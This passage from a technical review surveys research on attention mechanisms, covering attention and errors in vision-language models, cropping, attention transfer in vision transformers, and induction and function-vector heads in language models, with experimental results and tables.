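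The oracle provides the best evidence that location matters, because it recovered 16 to 23 points more than random attention of the same sharpness. The model's own pattern gave perhaps a quarter of that advantage, if any. Even with attention on the target, 40 to 51 percent of the gained questions stayed wrong.

### Correct attention with wrong answers

Such failures are also common outside latent reasoning. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, studied four vision-language models on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, such as signs and labels. For each part of the image, they divided the attention it received when the model was asked the question by the attention it received when the model was asked for a general description. This reduces the influence of parts that attract attention regardless of the question. They then compared the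 total of these ratios inside the box containing the answer with the average total for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image.

The ratio was above 1 in most layers and about equally high for right and wrong answers, so attending to the wrong place cannot be the usual reason for the errors. But a small box can have a ratio above 1 and still receive little of the attention to the image. If a box covers 0.5 percent of the image and receives three times the average attention, 98.5 percent of the attention to the image still goes elsewhere.

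Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same dissociation in several model families. Early layers attended mostly to the text, and deeper layers concentrated on the part of the image that contained the evidence, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right text, but its answer seemed to come from a familiar association between a brand and a product.

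*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the related belief that sharply focused attention indicates a reliable answer, and found almost no correlation in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate areas of focus and −0.012 with the entropy of the attention, a measure of its spread. A classifier using all 32 attention layers of one model distinguished right from wrong answers better, with an AUC of 0.725, but a classifier using a single layer's activations reached 0.956.

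Attention still mattered to the answers. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30 percent of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. Masking the same number of random patches would show how much of that loss is specific to the attended ones. Mann and colleagues also traced how the right answer's margin grew through the layers, and found that MLPs contributed 48 to 82 percent of the growth at the layer where visual information had its largest effect. Two runs with equally good attention can therefore differ greatly in how later steps use the information.

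### What cropping adds

If a model attends to the right region and still fails, giving it a better view of that region may help. Zhang and colleagues cropped the image around the answer, enlarged the crop and gave it to the model along with the original. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, rose from 39.4 to 70.0 percent when the answer covered less than 0.5 percent of the image, but only from 50.7 to 57.0 percent when the answer covered at least 5 percent.

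Using the model's own attention to choose the crop improved LLaVA-1.5 from 42.4 to 62.3 percent on V\*. About 15 of those 20 points depended on dividing the large photographs into blocks and computing attention for each block separately, because shrinking the whole photograph can erase a small object. So the model's attention helped show where to crop, but often only once the object was large enough to detect.

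A placebo comparison in *Look Where It Counts* (2026) suggests that the location of a crop matters more than the detail or extra tokens that any crop adds. On questions about object attributes, Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, had an accuracy of 70.4 percent without a crop, 71.4 percent with a random crop and 68.7 percent with a centre crop. Accuracy rose to 85.2 percent with a crop chosen by an automatic score and fell to 67.8 percent with the crop that scored worst. Location therefore accounts for 13.8 of the 14.8 points gained, the opposite of the result for HINT and SCR.

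A looser crop can work better than a tight one. On questions about the relative position of objects, the automatically chosen crop gave 80.3 percent, while a crop around the marked target gave 72.4 percent. *Look Where It Counts* attributes the difference to the tight crop removing the surroundings that such questions depend on.

A successful crop removes the background, spreads the region over more visual tokens, and can restore pixels that the model lost when it shrank the image. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these changes. They collected 2,753 failures from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all of which a crop from the original image corrects, and tested alternatives that need less computation. They compared each alternative with a placebo, the same operation on a random region of equal size.

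This table gives the percentage of failures that three of the alternatives fixed on two benchmarks, for images that the models had shrunk to half their pixels or fewer. The placebo results are in brackets.

| What the model receives | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the region's existing tokens | 14 (6) | 21 (15) | 27 (16) |
| The full image plus the region, encoded again at the same size | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
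| The full image plus the region, enlarged from the same pixels | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

The first row is close to a test of perfect attention, because deleting all image tokens outside the relevant region forces all the language model's attention to the image onto that region. Keeping only the relevant region fixed just 6 to 11 percentage points more failures than keeping a random region. Deleting most of the image may also disturb the model, which could hide some of the benefit. But enlarging the same pixels, which adds no new information, fixed about two thirds or more of the failures. In most of these cases, the image encoder had received enough detail but had packed it into too few tokens for the language model to use.

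The same limit may explain why so many V\* answers were still wrong with the oracle in the transplant experiment. The oracle moved attention to the target's tokens but could not improve the information in them.

The more the model shrank the image, the more a crop helps by supplying new pixels. When the shrunken image had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, 23 to 50 percent of the failures needed new pixels, depending on the benchmark. With four times fewer, the range was 12 to 23 percent. Questions about text needed new pixels most often. Enlarging the region helped with objects until each side was 6 to 12 times its original length, but for text the benefit levelled off at about four times.

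Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region in these tests. When the models had to predict it from the most heavily reduced images, their boxes covered the target for only 19 to 62 percent of the questions, which limits the claim that such models can locate the relevant region. The sample also includes only wrong answers that cropping the image corrects, so these percentages do not apply to wrong answers in general.

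Highlighting the relevant region helps less than enlarging it. Liu and colleagues averaged the attention of the layers that best located the evidence, smoothed the result, and used it to darken the rest of the image by up to half. This raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models. Instructing the models to attend to the evidence changed the share by less than a point in either direction. For technical reasons, four models used attention maps from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. The four that used their own maps still improved by about 5.5 points.

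That comparison did not include an equally strong mask over a random region, but a similar test by Ge and colleagues did. Covering everything outside the relevant region with a uniform colour fixed 23 to 38 percent of the failures in their test, compared with 9 to 15 percent for a random region. Removing distractions therefore helps on its own, though much less than enlargement does.

### False statements in a model's reasoning

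Some wrong answers remain even when the model can read the relevant detail. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) studied ten vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour for a wall, at the start of the reasoning and kept the image available throughout. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one.

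On photographs of everyday scenes, the models kept 94 percent of their correct answers when the inserted sentence was neutral. When it was false, they gave the right answer only 50 percent of the time and the answer implied by the falsehood 46 percent of the time. Uncertainty about the image does not explain this drop, because the models were right just 47.5 percent of the time even on questions they had originally answered with a probability above 0.99. Results ranged from 84 percent correct for Gemma-4-26B to 16 percent for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

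When Lyu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description containing the same fact, the average rose from 50 to 86 percent. The models can therefore reject a false sentence in their own reasoning, but they do so far less often when the evidence against it is visual.

Models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the relevant object, but they almost never questioned the sentence while reasoning. Steering their attention during generation did not help. Prompting them to check the claim made them reject true statements as well. Fine-tuning on examples of successful correction taught them to check such claims against the image, and the improvement carried over to false sentences worded differently.

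## Attention patterns copied from pretrained vision transformers

Redirecting a trained vision-language model's attention to the right object corrected only about half of its mistakes. Attention helps much more when the rest of the network can adapt to it. Researchers copied attention patterns from pretrained vision transformers into untrained ones, trained everything else from scratch, and obtained most or all of the accuracy that pretraining normally adds. This is the strongest evidence for an attention-based explanation, although the result doesn't hold for every pretrained network.

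A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually classifies images better if it first trains on another task, such as filling in hidden patches. The standard explanation is that this pretraining teaches the network useful features, the information its layers compute about each token. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) asked whether the benefit might come from the attention patterns instead. This question can be tested in a transformer because only attention moves information between tokens.

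### Attention Copy and Attention Distillation

Both methods use a pretrained teacher and a randomly initialised student. In Attention Copy, the teacher processes every image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's attention weights instead of computing its own. The student learns everything else from labelled images. The teacher stays frozen, and it has to run at test time too.

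In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own attention, and the training loss penalises it for departing from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\operatorname*{mean}_{h,i}\Big[-\sum_j \alpha^{T}_{ij}\log\alpha^{S}_{ij}\Big]$$

Here $\alpha^{T}_{ij}$ and $\alpha^{S}_{ij}$ are the teacher's and student's attention weights from patch i to patch j. The mean is over heads and patches, and the sum is over layers. If the teacher's weights on three patches are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the term in brackets is 1.10 for a student that gives each patch equal weight and 0.80, its minimum, for a student whose weights match the teacher's. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

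The main experiment used ViT-L, a network with 24 layers of 16 heads. The teacher was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a fraction of their patches, without labels. These are the ImageNet accuracies and the recovered fractions of the improvement from pretraining:

| What the student takes from the teacher | Accuracy | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
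| Nothing (training from scratch) | 83.0% | 0% |
| Attention patterns, copied | 85.1% | 78% |
| Attention patterns, distilled | 85.7% | 100% |
| Queries only, copied | 85.6% | 96% |
| Keys only, copied | 84.4% | 52% |
| Values only, copied | 84.4% | 52% |
| All weights (fine-tuning) | 85.7% | 100% |

For copied patterns, the calculation is (85.1 − 83.0)/(85.7 − 83.0) = 2.1/2.7, or 77.8 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation did better because the student can depart from the teacher's patterns where the new task requires it. Copying from a teacher fine-tuned for classification reached 85.6 percent, which supports this explanation. But the distilled student also trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, and the researchers chose the best of three values of λ. With λ at 1 instead of 3, distillation reached 85.3 percent, only 0.2 points more than copying.

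### Which parts of the attention matter

Copying only the teacher's queries worked better than copying its complete attention patterns. The student then learns its own keys, so its attention can differ from the teacher's. Its patterns were only somewhat similar to the teacher's. Copying the keys instead made the patterns more similar but gave lower accuracy. Li and colleagues caution that such comparisons are unreliable because heads can divide the same overall pattern among themselves in different ways. They do not claim to understand fully why copying queries works so well.

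A student that copies the values receives the teacher's features but must learn for itself where to attend. It recovered about half of the improvement. The fractions recovered by copying queries and by copying values add up to far more than 100 percent, which means that the two can partly substitute for each other.

Copying attention patterns in more layers always helped, and the later layers mattered more. Copying from only the last 15 of the 24 layers gave nearly the full benefit, as did copying only the first 12 of the 16 heads in each layer. Li and colleagues infer that a student can learn good low-level features by itself if it has the patterns for combining them in later layers.

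The patterns also have to fit the particular image. When every image received the same patterns, averaged over many images, accuracy was 79.7 percent, lower than training from scratch. Giving all the patches of an image the same pattern resulted in 79.9 percent accuracy. Averaging over heads or layers reduced accuracy less, to 82.2 and 82.7 percent respectively.

As a control, Li and colleagues used an untrained teacher. Copying its attention patterns gave 72.7 percent and distilling them gave 76.3, so not every attention pattern helps. However, an untrained transformer attends almost uniformly, so its patterns differ from the MAE teacher's in how sharply they focus as well as where. Copying them also lowers accuracy, and that loss accounts for most of the 12.4-point gap between the two teachers. Patterns that the MAE teacher computed for other images would be a better control, because they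 are equally sharp but wrong for the image being classified.

A teacher needs its own features to compute its attention patterns, so even a perfect placebo could not fully separate the effect of transplanted patterns from the effect of those features. The MAE patterns often separate the object from the background before the student has learned anything, and the researchers count about ten million independent numbers in the patterns for each image. Attention Copy therefore shows that a student can do without direct access to the pretrained features, but it still benefits from the information about the image that the teacher extracted with them.

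### Whether the student relearns the teacher's features

Li and colleagues tested whether the student used the large amount of information available to it to reconstruct the teacher. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares the activations of two networks on a scale from 0 to 1. Students with copied or distilled attention were about as dissimilar to the fine-tuned network as a network trained from scratch. Their predictions also differed from the fine-tuned network's. Averaging the outputs of the distilled student and the fine-tuned network raised accuracy to 86.3 percent, 0.6 points above either alone.

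A student trained to match the teacher's features instead of its attention reached only 81.3 percent. Training from scratch gave 79.7 percent in that comparison, rather than the 83.0 of the main experiment, so feature matching still recovered about 27 percent of the improvement. The researchers attribute the low figure to MAE's features, which suit reconstruction better than classification and change considerably in the later layers during fine-tuning. Feature matching is therefore a poor test of whether pretrained features matter, because it keeps training the student to reproduce them, while fine-tuning only starts from them.

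### Where attention transfer falls short

Attention transfer recovered less when the images changed. The networks in the table's ImageNet rows were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested on a different test set. In the iNaturalist rows, the students learned to identify species using attention from a teacher pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Copied | Distilled | Recovered by distillation |
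|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 72.4 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 88% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 32.0 | 56.5 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 91% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0 | 45.2 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, sculpture) | 51.9 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 64% |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 75% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 63% |
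| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 78% |

Changing the pretraining data could remove almost all the benefit of copying attention. With a teacher pretrained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, copying attention reached 83.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, 0.1 points more than training from scratch, while fine-tuning reached 85.2 percent.

Copying also did worse than training from scratch in some cases without such a change. Patterns from MoCo-v3, a teacher trained to recognise altered versions of the same image, gave 82.5 percent, compared with 83.0 from scratch. In the smaller ViT-B, copied MAE patterns gave 82.0 percent, compared with 82.5. Distillation beat training from scratch in both cases, but from MoCo-v3 it recovered only 0.3 of the 1.0-point improvement.

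Distilled students may be weaker on unfamiliar images partly because their training stopped too early. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) repeated the distillation experiment with smaller networks and 100 ImageNet classes. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on the shifted test sets divided by ordinary accuracy on the same classes. When training stopped because ordinary accuracy had levelled off, distilled students were 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points less robust than fine-tuned networks in three pairs of runs. After the full 300 epochs, the gaps were 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points. The students' attention hardly changed during the extra training, so the added robustness must have come from other parts of the network.

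Matching the teacher's attention did not guarantee robustness either. The distilled students' patterns were on average 97 times closer to the teacher's than the fine-tuned networks' patterns were, yet the fine-tuned networks were at least as robust. Ponnock also added a penalty that made the patterns of different patches less alike and found no detectable effect on robustness, though with three runs per setting, an effect of a few points could have gone undetected. On artificially corrupted images, the one fine-tuned network tested kept a lead of about 4.5 points even over fully trained students. Nobody has tested whether longer training would close the gap in ViT-L.

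### Twenty teachers

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tried 20 teachers from 11 families of pretrained networks. Attention transfer helped with seven families, including MAE, MoCo-v3 and DeiT, which learns from labelled images. It failed with the other four:

- DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images
- a version of DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers
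- CLIP, which learns from images and their captions
- BEiTv2, which learns to fill in hidden patches

Students of these teachers scored up to 5.1 points lower than students trained from scratch. The outcome was the same for all network sizes within a family and varied little between runs. For the six small teachers, the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.17 points.

These results do not directly replicate the earlier ones, because Qin and colleagues' Attention Copy method copies and freezes the teacher's projection weights, the matrices that attention heads apply to the token vectors. It does not copy the attention patterns, which also depend on the vectors that enter each layer. Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, note that copied query and key matrices may therefore no longer produce the patterns they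 had learned. Qin and colleagues describe the copied students' patterns as the teacher's "by construction", which is true of the original method but not of frozen weights. Their Attention Distillation is closer to the original method, and the same four families failed with it.

The length of training also differs. In their main comparison, Qin and colleagues trained for 20 epochs. A ViT-B without a teacher reached only 69.0 percent, and distilling attention from MAE added 8.1 points. In the longer experiments of Li and colleagues, a network of the same size reached 82.5 percent from scratch, and distillation from MAE added 0.9 points. Most of the 8.1 points therefore probably reflect faster learning rather than a better final network. Short training is less likely to explain the failures, because they persisted when Qin and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs.

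### Restoring the teacher's architecture

The networks in all four failing families contain components that the standard student lacks. DINOv2 and BEiTv2 use LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each attention layer and MLP by learned factors before adding it to the residual stream. CLIP has an extra normalisation step before the first layer. BEiTv2 also adds a learned number to each matching score based on the relative position of the two patches.

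Qin and colleagues added these components to the student with random initial values, so that they contained no pretrained knowledge. Transfer then improved accuracy for all four families. The components did not help by themselves, since students that had them but no teacher did worse than standard ones. Combining the reported baselines and changes gives approximately these accuracies for the small DINOv2 teacher:

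| Student | No teacher | Copied projection weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| With LayerScale | 60.1% | 73.8% |

LayerScale alone lowers accuracy by 3.0 points and the copied weights alone lower it by 3.2, but together they raise it by 10.7. In mediation analysis terms, the gain comes almost entirely from the interaction between the two. A researcher who tested only the standard student would conclude that DINOv2's attention is useless, while one who tested only the student with LayerScale would credit it with a large improvement. The paper reports a gain of 13.7 points because its baseline is the student with LayerScale but without the copied weights, which scores 3.0 points below the standard student.

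Copying attention patterns from BEiTv2 improved accuracy only when the student had both LayerScale and the position term. With both, copying raised accuracy by 17.9 points over the modified student's baseline. It lowered accuracy by 4.5 points in the standard student, by 2.1 points with LayerScale only, and by 1.3 points with the position term only.

To find out why the standard students fail, the researchers measured how closely the distilled students' attention matched their teachers'. The match was almost perfect in the first nine of the twelve layers. In the last three, a standard student's attention differed sharply from the teacher's, while a student with the right components stayed close to it in all twelve. The experiment therefore did not test whether the teacher's patterns are useful in the last three layers, because the standard student never acquired them.

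But failed matching cannot be the only problem, because distilling only the first nine layers of DINOv2 still left the student 3.2 points below training from scratch. Increasing the penalty on the last three layers tenfold made the deficit 8.6 points. Qin and colleagues conclude that a pattern works only with the scaling, normalisation and position information under which the teacher learned it. They propose testing this directly by pretraining two otherwise identical teachers, one with the extra components and one without, but have not run the experiment.

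Their results also rule out worse attention maps as the reason some teachers fail. They turned each map into boxes around the regions with the most attention and scored how well these boxes matched the marked objects in 2,000 photographs. Of the four teachers, the two successful ones had the highest and lowest scores, 79.9 for DINO (DINOv2's predecessor) and 51.6 for DeiT. The two that failed, DINOv2 and CLIP, scored 69.8 and 68.9. Adding the missing components to the student raised its accuracy with both DINOv2 and BEiTv2, but its localisation score rose from 76.1 to 83.7 with DINOv2 and fell from 68.2 to 51.6 with BEiTv2. A map that accurately locates the object is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for successful transfer, though four teachers are too few to exclude a weak relationship.

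### Features as another route to the same improvement

Li and colleagues concluded that pretrained features are not essential, but a comparison by Qin and colleagues indicates that they are very useful. Transferring only the attention from DeiT-S, a small DeiT network, added 5.7 points, while transferring only the MLP layers added 11.7. Transferring the values alone helped about as much as transferring the queries or keys, which fits the earlier finding that copied values recover half of the improvement in ViT-L.

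The comparison is limited because DeiT had already learned to classify ImageNet from labels, so its MLPs contain features learned for that task. The 5.7 points also depend on the set-up and don't measure what attention can contribute in general, since the same teacher's attention added 12.2 points in the main benchmark. Still, the MLP result shows that pretrained features can greatly improve a network that has to learn its attention from scratch. The diabetes classifiers showed a similar overlap, since either learned attention or a recurrent encoder was enough for most of the gain.

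Attention transfer does not show how a fine-tuned network achieves its accuracy. The distilled student reaches 85.7 percent with the teacher's attention and new features, and the fine-tuned network reaches the same accuracy with pretrained attention and features. Measuring how much the fine-tuned network relies on its pretrained attention would require repeating the fine-tuning with the attention reset and the other pretrained weights kept.

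The component that contributes most to the gain also varies with the network and the task. *Breaking the Scale Barrier* (2026) describes a method for initialising small networks with compressed weights from larger ones. In a small DeiT network, transferring only the MLP weights gave 54.8 percent accuracy, compared with 55.3 percent for all the weights. In BERT, by contrast, transferring the attention weights helped more than transferring the MLP weights. The average score on a set of language tasks was 53.3 without transfer, 58.1 with MLP weights, 63.6 with attention weights and 64.6 with all the weights.

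Coser and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on attention in transformers pretrained to reconstruct their own training data and then trained to classify it. On CIFAR-10 images read as a sequence of pixels, this pretraining raised accuracy from 50.3 to 72.1 percent. Keeping only the pretrained attention weights gave 53.2 percent. Also keeping the pretrained normalisation and input layers gave 71.4 percent, nearly the whole improvement. Keeping those layers with the pretrained MLPs instead of the attention weights gave 49.5 percent. The attention weights were crucial, but they needed inputs like those they were trained on.

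A different attention formula can have the same effect as different inputs. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) copied attention weights from ordinary vision transformers into models with linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a calculation whose compute grows much more slowly with the number of patches. On ImageNet, with DeiT weights and ViT-B students, copying the attention weights changed accuracy from 79.6 to 79.8 percent in one linear design and from 76.5 to 75.6 percent in another. Copying the MLP weights provided most of the benefit of pretraining. Training the students to match the output of the teacher's attention layers recovered much of the rest, but that output is a weighted sum of values, so matching it transfers features as well as the attention pattern.

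## Learned attention and in-context learning in language models

The students in the attention transfer experiments received patterns that another network had learned, but language models have to learn their own attention patterns from text. Researchers have tested which abilities depend on this learning. Most of the work concerns in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt while the model's parameters stay fixed. For example, a model can continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo" without specific training to name capitals. In-context learning must involve attention because no other step moves information between tokens, but it is less clear which patterns it needs and whether the model has to learn them.

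### How an induction head works

The best-understood pattern belongs to the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose that the text reads "Ann Lee met Ann" and that each word is one token. Two heads in different layers then work together to predict "Lee":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at "Lee" now also records that "Ann" came just before.
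2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "Ann". This query matches the keys of tokens that have "Ann" just before them, so most of the attention weight goes to "Lee".
3. The head's value and output matrices copy the identity of "Lee" into the final token's vector, which raises the score of "Lee" as the next word.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy. The score measures only where the head attends, so a head can score highly without copying anything.

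### A sudden improvement early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, measured in nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means that this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

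In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot pass information from one head to another, developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. Predictions for individual words also changed as copying would suggest. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

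The timing could have another cause. Models may learn in this period to combine heads across layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. Each head's key became a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys:

$$k_j\;\rightarrow\;\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

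With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is better evidence than the timing alone, although the new keys would help any mechanism that uses the previous token.

Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations in small models with MLPs only suggestive, because MLPs and attention can interact. They did no ablations in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and for some of these models they had as few as 15 snapshots from training. In the largest model, they found induction heads with more abstract behaviour. One attended to the corresponding words in a translation, and another put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier examples from the right category. These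 examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of a large model's performance depends on them.

### Function-vector heads

A lower loss late in a text is different from learning a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured both in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about the task that the examples demonstrate. For example, a function vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms when a researcher inserts it into a prompt without examples (*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, 2026).

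To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The induction and function-vector scores mostly selected different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 percent of heads by each score did not overlap. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so an experiment that ablates induction heads can easily remove function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

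They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating random heads, though other heads may have compensated. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the effects of ablating the two types grew with model size. On the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, but this difference shrank in larger models.

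Crosbie and Shutova report an apparently contrary result in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they ablated a small share of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32 percent, to near random guessing, and on language tasks the examples in the prompt lost most of their benefit. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such ablations also removed heads with function-vector behaviour, which may explain the result. However, they did not test those two models, and abstract pattern tasks may depend more on copying than the tasks they used.

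Their comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they selected these heads by measuring an effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads only by their attention on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The function-vector selection and the ablations also act on a head's whole output, not just its attention pattern. Not every function-vector head helps, since *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* divides those in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers", which suppress the answer.

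How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations in an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters and in two variants of it. One variant grew from four layers by repeatedly duplicating some of them, and the other ran a block of eight layers twice. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models, but ablating many induction heads did more damage in the two variants than in the ordinary model. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

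### Whether induction heads have to come first

Function-vector heads might still need induction heads in order to develop. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

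Another possible explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But ablating function-vector heads without notable induction scores still reduced accuracy substantially, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The order of events alone doesn't establish either explanation. Suppressing induction heads during training would be a better test.

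In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model but left out of the training loss every token that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. These made up 31.7 percent of all tokens. The resulting model developed one attention head with a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, compared with 12 out of 128 in a model trained normally.

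The suppression worked because of which tokens were left out of training, not how many. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy. A placebo model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, reached 93.5 percent, while the model trained without copyable tokens reached only 13.3 percent.

The loss of copying did little harm to tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a capital. The new model averaged 19.5 percent accuracy on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the new model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1. The new model's lead may partly reflect a learned tendency to avoid words already in the prompt, which helps when the right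 answer is never among them.

Both models acquired these abilities at about the same time, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered in the new model. Few-shot learning therefore does not require the sudden appearance of strong induction heads. Weak induction could still contribute, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it. The main comparison also uses only one training run per model, although supplementary runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

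Şahin and colleagues also found that some heads attended to the right place but had the wrong effect. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six in the new model lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

### Random queries and keys

The experiments so far ask which learned patterns matter. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, asked whether training needs to adjust the attention parameters at all. In their Frozen-QK model, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values while everything else learns. The matching score between tokens i and j is then

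$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{h_i^{T}M\,h_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad M=W_Q^{T}W_K$$

M never changes, but the vectors h differ between texts and change during training, so the attention weights do too. For example, suppose M scores a candidate by multiplying the first component of the token's vector by the second component of the candidate's, and ignore the division by √d. If the token and two candidates each have the vector (1, 0), both candidates score 0 and get half the attention each. If training changes one candidate's vector to (1, 2), its score rises to 2 and its weight to 0.88, so the model has learned a new attention pattern with the same random M.

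Their second model, MixiT, does not allow this because it replaces the attention weights with a fixed matrix, $I+W-\bar W$. The identity matrix $I$ preserves each token's own vector, $W$ contains random numbers, and subtracting the averages $\bar W$ makes the weights for each token sum to 1. The weight between the fifth and second positions, for example, is the same for every text and does not change during training.

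Dong and colleagues compared the models on retrieval and on predicting the next word. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 random pairs followed by the first item of one pair, and must supply the second. In a harder version, it must repeat such a lookup up to 16 times in a row. They report language modelling results in log perplexity, which is the average loss. Perplexity is e raised to that power, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

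| Test | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated retrieval, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Wikitext, log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Wikitext, perplexity | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| FineWeb-Edu, perplexity | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

Picking the second item of a random pair in the list would score about 13 percent on the retrieval task, so MixiT's 11.2 percent suggests that it had not learned to find the right pair. Frozen-QK solved the task by forming an induction head. A head in its first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in its second layer attended to the right answer.

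An experiment by Şahin and colleagues helps explain how random matrices can do this. They copied the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some random heads therefore already have a slight tendency to match prefixes, which training the rest of the network could strengthen.

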